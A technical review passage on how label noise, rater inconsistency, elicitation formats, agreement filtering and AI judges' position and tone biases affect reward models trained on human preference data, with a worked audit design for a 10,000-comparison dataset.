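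Random label errors also produced what looks like a systematic shift toward longer answers. In the DeBERTa models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With half flipped, the labels carried no information, but longer answers still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random flips don't favor length, so this tendency must have come from the model or its training, which apparently have more influence on the scores when the labels are weak.

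Wu tested selection by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and treating the model trained on the original labels as the correct judge. The benefit of picking the highest-scoring answer shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Even so, every corrupted reward model scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew. This is bound to happen because the maximum of more scores is larger, so a rising reward during training is weak evidence that the answers are improving.

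Real preference data already contain errors. If raters reverse 18% to 32% of their choices on a retest, and each pair has a right answer, then about 10% to 20% of single judgements are wrong. Wu estimates that the Anthropic labels already contained 10% to 15% noise, so the experimental flips added to existing errors.

Errors in close pairs did the most damage. Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps in one test and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for flipping the clear pairs.

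The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't predict this, because flipping a label changes the training step on that pair's score gap by the same amount whether the pair is close or not. The difference must therefore come from how the models generalize. Wu doesn't establish the mechanism or say which model's score gaps were used to sort the pairs.

If the result holds for larger reward models, format effects are a concern, because they also fall mostly on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, while a change of format would reverse only some of them, and not always in the same direction.

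Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Which pairs and which raters stay in the data

Developers often remove noisy labels, which can also change what the reward model learns. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One set contained the comparisons with the most agreement between raters, one contained those with the least, one covered a spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample.

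The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement was clearly the least accurate on 1,267 test comparisons. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the most agreement. Gooding and Mansoor argue that a model learns only obvious lessons from unanimous pairs, because the worse summary often has a glaring fault.

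The selection also affected which qualities the rewards followed. They compared the scores of each reward model with expert ratings of other summaries, using Kendall's tau:

| Pairs used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| A spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Least agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A developer who kept only the pairs that raters agreed on would get a reward that follows factual accuracy closely but is worse at recognizing relevant content. The format helps determine which pairs show agreement, so a form without a tie button, or with a rule about length, would leave a different set of pairs after the same filter.

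Ghafouri and colleagues removed raters instead of pairs and reported that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts in PluriHarms changed. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, from the whole group and from its more and less consistent halves, and counted a score above 50 as harmful.

This result shows that the verdicts depend on which raters stay in the data. It doesn't measure an effect of format, because everyone answered the same question on the same scale. It also doesn't show that the remaining raters were more accurate, since stricter people could have different standards. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they split the raters at random, which would be a useful baseline.

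The format affects how much filtering by consistency matters. The consistent half's harm scores are 13 points higher on average than the other half's. If that gap holds for every prompt, their scores are about 6.6 points above the overall average, which can push a borderline prompt over the threshold of 50. A uniform difference like this would not affect a Bradley-Terry model trained on which of two prompts each person scored higher. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

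### Pooling answers from several formats

Preference data are expensive, so developers have good reason to combine old ratings, new comparisons and public datasets. The reward model is then trained on one collection of labels, with no record of which format produced each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but does not appear in the training data, including differences between raters and between instructions.

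When raters compare two responses, the reward model learns a blend of the formats' effects, as it does when raters follow different priority rules. Suppose that, for the pair in which the longer response is worse by 0.3, one format adds 0.5 for length and another adds nothing. Raters choose the longer response 55% of the time in the first format and 43% in the second. If each format supplies half the data, the pooled share is 49% and the model learns almost no difference between the responses. Once the first format supplies more than about 60% of the data, the longer response gets the higher reward. The developer's mix of formats then determines which response ranks higher, although nobody intended it to.

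Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average share of wins against all the others. This happens because the Bradley-Terry fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, a response with more total wins must therefore get a higher score.

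Suppose 60% of the data come from a format in which raters prefer A to B and B to C, and 40% from one in which they prefer B to C and C to A:

| Comparison | Share won by the first response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 100% |

A beats both B and C, but its average share of wins is 60%, while B's is 70%. The fitted reward scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of those comparisons. If the developer deletes C from the data, A scores higher than B. Whether training favors A or B therefore depends on whether the data includes C, which is worse than B in both formats.

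Wu's reward models were trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the Anthropic dataset together, though the two had different instructions. This may be one reason they were right on only about two thirds of the pairs even before any flipping.

Developers can also combine ratings and pairwise choices by giving each a separate role. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* does this with expert judgements of paintings, using pairwise choices to set the order and the ratings that experts agreed on to fix the scale. Scores from choices alone can't be compared across separate sets of paintings. Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings and then trained it on choices, which raised its RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7. Training in the reverse order gave 92.2, perhaps because a model trained on choices first can produce scores far outside the range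 of the ratings.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up ratings and comparisons in one statistical model. Each item has a single hidden value, which determines both how likely it is to get a thumbs up and how likely it is to win a comparison. A comparison provides information about both items, instead of just one. The method uses both formats because ratings can be cheaper but are poor at separating nearly equal items.

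Fitting one model to both choices and ratings works only if the two formats measure the same value. If raters give more weight to accuracy when they choose and to warmth when they rate, no single hidden value underlies both, and the model estimates a mix of the two. The evidence so far suggests that this assumption is roughly right when responses clearly differ and least reliable when they are similar.

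### Large gaps and close calls

The results that seem to conflict mostly concern gaps of different sizes. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, both reward models beat random selection whether people rated or chose. Only the smaller difference between the two reward models depended on the test format. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues' three formats ranked the chatbots in the same order on average, but gave different results on whether personal tuning was better than pooled tuning.

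RewardBench results show a similar contrast, with the choice of labels and loss mattering more when the two answers were closer in quality. Wang and colleagues trained nine rating-based and Bradley-Terry models, which all scored between 95.0 and 98.9 in a category that pairs good answers with bad ones. The same models scored between 78.5 and 85.7 in a category that pairs great answers with good ones.

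An overall ordering can therefore stay stable even when the reward for particular answers changes. Similarly, the form used in the hate-speech experiment affected what models learned about offensive language more clearly than what they learned about hate speech.

Developers often have to choose between models of similar quality, because a new version is usually only slightly better than the last. If the new version wins 52% of comparisons, its advantage in score is 0.08. The possible position effect in HelpSteer2-Preference was larger, at about 0.13, and a bias toward longer answers could be larger still.

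## Collecting data that reveals or reduces the effects

Most preference datasets hold one answer per rater for each pair, all given on the same form. Nobody can work out afterwards how much those answers depended on the form, so a developer has to build the checks into the collection. The main options are:

| Measure | What it reveals or reduces | Extra cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
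| Shuffling and recording the order | Position bias | Almost none | Strong, because it stops position from favoring one model |
| Repeated items | Inconsistent answers | About 5% more judgements | Measures the problem, but has no test on trained rewards |
| Reworded instructions | Shifts caused by wording | Writing time | Measures the problem, but has no test on trained rewards |
| A second format on a subsample | Shifts between formats | One more judgement per pair | Training on ratings and then choices raised a RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7 |
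| A "no preference" option | Guesses by undecided raters | Fewer labels with a winner | No direct comparison on the same pairs |
| Piloted instructions | Criteria that people read differently | The pilot raters' time | Detailed criteria raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 for hate speech |
| A statistical model with terms for position and rater | Leans and careless raters | None if the data record both | Good for position, less clear for raters |

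### Running the checks

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that each rater see 5% to 8% of their items twice, in different sessions if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual rater. That many repeats can only identify raters who answer almost at random, because someone who would repeat 80% of their answers in the long run will usually score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats.

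Developers probably can't avoid the need for repeated questions by hiring more consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from raters' age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits, and found almost no relationship. Their measure of inconsistency didn't use repeated questions, though, so a study that does might find one.

A developer can test the effect of wording without collecting extra judgements by showing different versions of a question to different raters. The versions must mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a criterion. They estimate that writing 1,000 reworded pairs takes two to four hours, but that is only 7 to 14 seconds per pair, so a developer should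 allow much more time.

Whether raters need a "no preference" button depends on the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), raters compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five qualities, with a tie option for each. They chose a tie for 13.8% of pairs on overall quality, 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety. Forcing a choice on safety would have produced mostly guesses.

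A separate "cannot judge" button distinguishes raters who don't know which response is better from raters who find the two equal. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers not to penalize raters for using it, and to treat frequent use as a sign of unclear criteria. A tie button also allows an attention check in which both responses are identical. Qiu and colleagues included such pairs when they asked people how similar two answers were.

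A statistical model can use data that the developer already has. Adding each rater's own position lean to the sensitivity term gives

$$P_i(A \text{ over } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta_i (r_A - r_B) + b_i s\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is how closely rater $i$ follows the scores, $b_i$ is the rater's lean towards the second response, and $s$ is +1 if A came second and −1 if it came first. With 200 judgements from one person, the standard error of $b_i$ is at best about 0.14. The model will expose someone who always clicks on the left, but it can't reliably detect a lean that turns an even pair into 53 to 47 for that one person.

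*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is from their votes between a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while casual users may pick either, so the developer can remove the votes of people who seem not to be reading. However, someone who reads carefully and likes the weaker model's style will also look inattentive.

### How many repeats a developer needs

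Suppose a developer expects raters to change 32% of their answers, as in the three-day retest, and wants to measure that rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The number of repeats is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.32 \times 0.68}{0.05^2} \approx 334$$

where $p$ is the expected flip rate and $d$ the margin of error. So the developer needs about 330 independent repeats, against the 75 in the retest. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

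The repeats are rarely independent, because some people are steadier than others. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants the flip rate of the people who made the dataset and all of them repeat their share. It does matter for predicting how the next group of raters will behave. If each rater repeats $m$ items and the changes within one person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ repeats are worth only

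$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.05, 500 repeats from 50 people are worth about 345, which gives a margin of 5 points. The same 500 repeats from five people are worth about 84, and the margin is 10 points. Ghafouri and colleagues use five people in their worked example, so spreading the work more widely would make the same money go further.

A flip rate also needs a baseline to show whether format affects answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measure one for AI judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They send each prompt twice unchanged and once with a change, such as swapped answers. They then subtract the rate at which verdicts differ between the identical prompts from the rate at which they differ after the change, and call the result the excess. If 32% of human raters' answers change on exact repeats and 40% change when the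 format is different, the excess is 8 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 560 repeats of each kind.

### An audit for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose 50 raters make 200 comparisons each, choosing one of two responses with no tie button. The following audit fits into that work:

| Part | Comparisons | Extra judgements | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order shuffled and recorded | All 10,000 | 0 | An average lean of about 1.4 points from an even split |
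| Second wording of the instructions | 1,000 | 0 | A change of about 5 points in how often, say, the longer response wins |
| "No preference" button, followed by a forced choice | Another 1,000 | 0 | How many choices come from undecided raters, and which way they lean |
| Exact repeats, a week later | 500 | 500 | The flip rate, to within about 4 points |
| Second format, a week later | Another 500 | 500 | About 9 points more reversals than on exact repeats |

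The audit adds 1,000 judgements to the original 10,000, or 10%. At the $0.50 per judgement that Ghafouri and colleagues assume, it adds $500 to a $5,000 project. Mikhailov and colleagues paid raters $25 an hour, and each comparison took 12 minutes because raters had to judge five qualities and explain each choice. At that rate, the audit would add $5,000 to a $50,000 project. If three people judge every pair, the same audit adds about 3%.

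Each rater should do 20 comparisons with the second wording and 20 with the extra button, in blocks that start at random points in the queue. If only five raters saw the second wording, the developer couldn't separate its effect from those raters' habits, even with the same total of 1,000 comparisons. Each rater also does ten exact repeats and ten comparisons in the second format, where they rate both responses side by side. The week's delay matters because people who answer both questions on one form tend to make their answers match.

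The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the two formats produce equally many reversals each way, the developer can treat the difference as noise and use the cheaper format. If most reversals favor one kind of response, such as longer ones, the developer has to decide which format is closer to what users want, which the audit can't show. The audit also can't detect a criterion that all raters misread in the same way, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters for the most important datasets.

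*LLMAdBench* split its existing judgements at random and checked whether both halves gave the same result. This check needs no new answers, but it only measures random noise. If every rater leans towards the second response, both halves will show that lean and still agree closely.

### Filtering by agreement

Many developers remove answers that disagree instead of collecting more. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 by removing outlying answers, pairs with wide disagreement, and pairs whose average answer rounded to zero.

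The filter could produce almost all of that gain even if the raters weren't reading. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six options, from −3 to +3, at random. Their kappa is 0. The three answers can fall in 216 ways, and the filter keeps the 60 in which all three are within two points of each other. In 54 of these, all three answers favor the same response, because any three answers on one side of the scale are within two points. The other six mix −1 and +1. For the kept answers,

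$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1.47}{8.6} \approx 0.83$$

where 1.47 is the average squared difference between two raters of the same pair, and 8.6 is the difference expected if the kept answers had nothing to do with each other. Dropping the six mixed cases, whose averages round to zero, raises kappa to 0.86. The real raters scored 0.843 and 0.878 at the same two stages.

So the final kappa can't distinguish careful raters from random ones, but the raw figure of 0.489 can. The share of pairs that the filter removes can too, though this depends on the number of raters. With three random raters, the filter would remove 72% of pairs because their ratings were too far apart, whereas Wang and colleagues lost 10%. With five random raters it would remove none, because at least three of the five must be on the same side. The filter therefore becomes easier to pass when a developer hires more raters per pair.

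The filter also treats similar disagreements very differently. If four raters answer −3, −3, +3 and +3, the filter drops the pair. If a fifth rater adds another −3, the pair stays with a label of −3, as though everyone had found Response 1 much better. The reward model's training data therefore either omits the pair or shows no sign of the disagreement. The filter also drops close calls such as −1, −1 and +1. In the sample of HelpSteer2 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues read, most were about length, formatting and taste, so the filter probably removes many such pairs.

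Nobody seems to have tested whether training on filtered preference data produces a reward model that better matches people's preferences on pairs they disagree about. RewardBench can't test this because every pair in it has an intended winner. Developers can make later tests possible by storing every raw answer alongside the filtered label, at almost no cost.

Some filters use a reward model to identify wrong labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps a pair if the preferences of two reward models match its label and flips the label if they don't. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. With a single small reward model, those figures were only 69% and 57%. The results depend heavily on the quality of the filter, and flipping labels with the small model would have been only slightly better than choosing at random.

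Raters can also settle their disagreements by talking. For *EditScore* (2025), a dataset of judgements about edited images, two raters discussed each case. This raised full agreement by about 12% on one of the rated qualities, and a single pair's rankings matched the majority vote of a larger expert group more than 97% of the time. But the raters' answers are no longer independent, because each has heard the other's opinion before answering. Recording both answers before the discussion would preserve the original disagreement.

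### Replacing people with AI judges

A developer can have an AI judge repeat a comparison as often as needed, so its random noise is easy to measure and reduce. But Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that AI annotators matched domain experts only about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human annotators.

Smaller and older models can be as inconsistent as human raters. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human labels. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases. Any two of its runs therefore agreed, on average, in 61% to 74% of cases, which is similar to the 68% of verdicts that people repeated after three days.

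Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of similar answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. The flip rate for the same answers would be higher, at about 20%. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, lowered the share of differing verdicts to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

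Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 votes from an AI judge matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. Voting reduces random noise, but it can't correct a judge's consistent bias. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so elicitation format affects AI judges too. Removing the randomness doesn't make a judge more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested models on spotting factual errors in summaries, Qwen scored 79.2% without randomness, 79.4% in a typical run with it, and 80.6% with the majority of three runs.

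Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time (reliability above 0.95), but their shares of verdicts for the first response were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from 50%, respectively. The rough method that gave 0.13 for HelpSteer2-Preference gives $b$ values of about 0.5 and 0.8 for these two judges. The share was only 0.4 points away from 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4.

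An even split doesn't mean that a judge ignores the order. Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the responses and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. Four judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Distance from an even split (Norman and colleagues) | Verdicts unchanged after a swap (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 points | 87.4% |
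| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 points | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 points | 70.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro split its verdicts almost evenly and still changed 13% of them after the order was swapped. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each order only once, so some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Across all twelve judges, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same, but that average includes several small models that often failed to give a usable answer.

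The problem is much smaller in current models. Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers changed their verdicts hardly more often than repeating the same comparison did. They also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper alternative that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges and repeat their verdicts more reliably, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A developer who chose a judge by retest agreement alone could therefore pick one with these biases.

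Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. When one of Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label, usually because they named a winner where the person saw a tie. A majority vote of the five was no better than the best single judge. Only one person labeled each pair, so some of these apparent mistakes may be the labeler's.

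Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that their labels are right, because the judges can make the same errors. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), relabeling the data with other AI judges left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged and reversed only 1.2%. People reverse far more of their choices on a retest. But the judges' low reversal rate could come from shared errors and from the fixed procedure that turned their labels into preferences, which hides many of their disagreements.

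Developers still need human labels to check an AI judge against. If people and the judge agree on about 80% of pairs, 500 labels are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 3.5 percentage points. The raters have to answer before they see the judge's verdict, or the measured agreement will be inflated.
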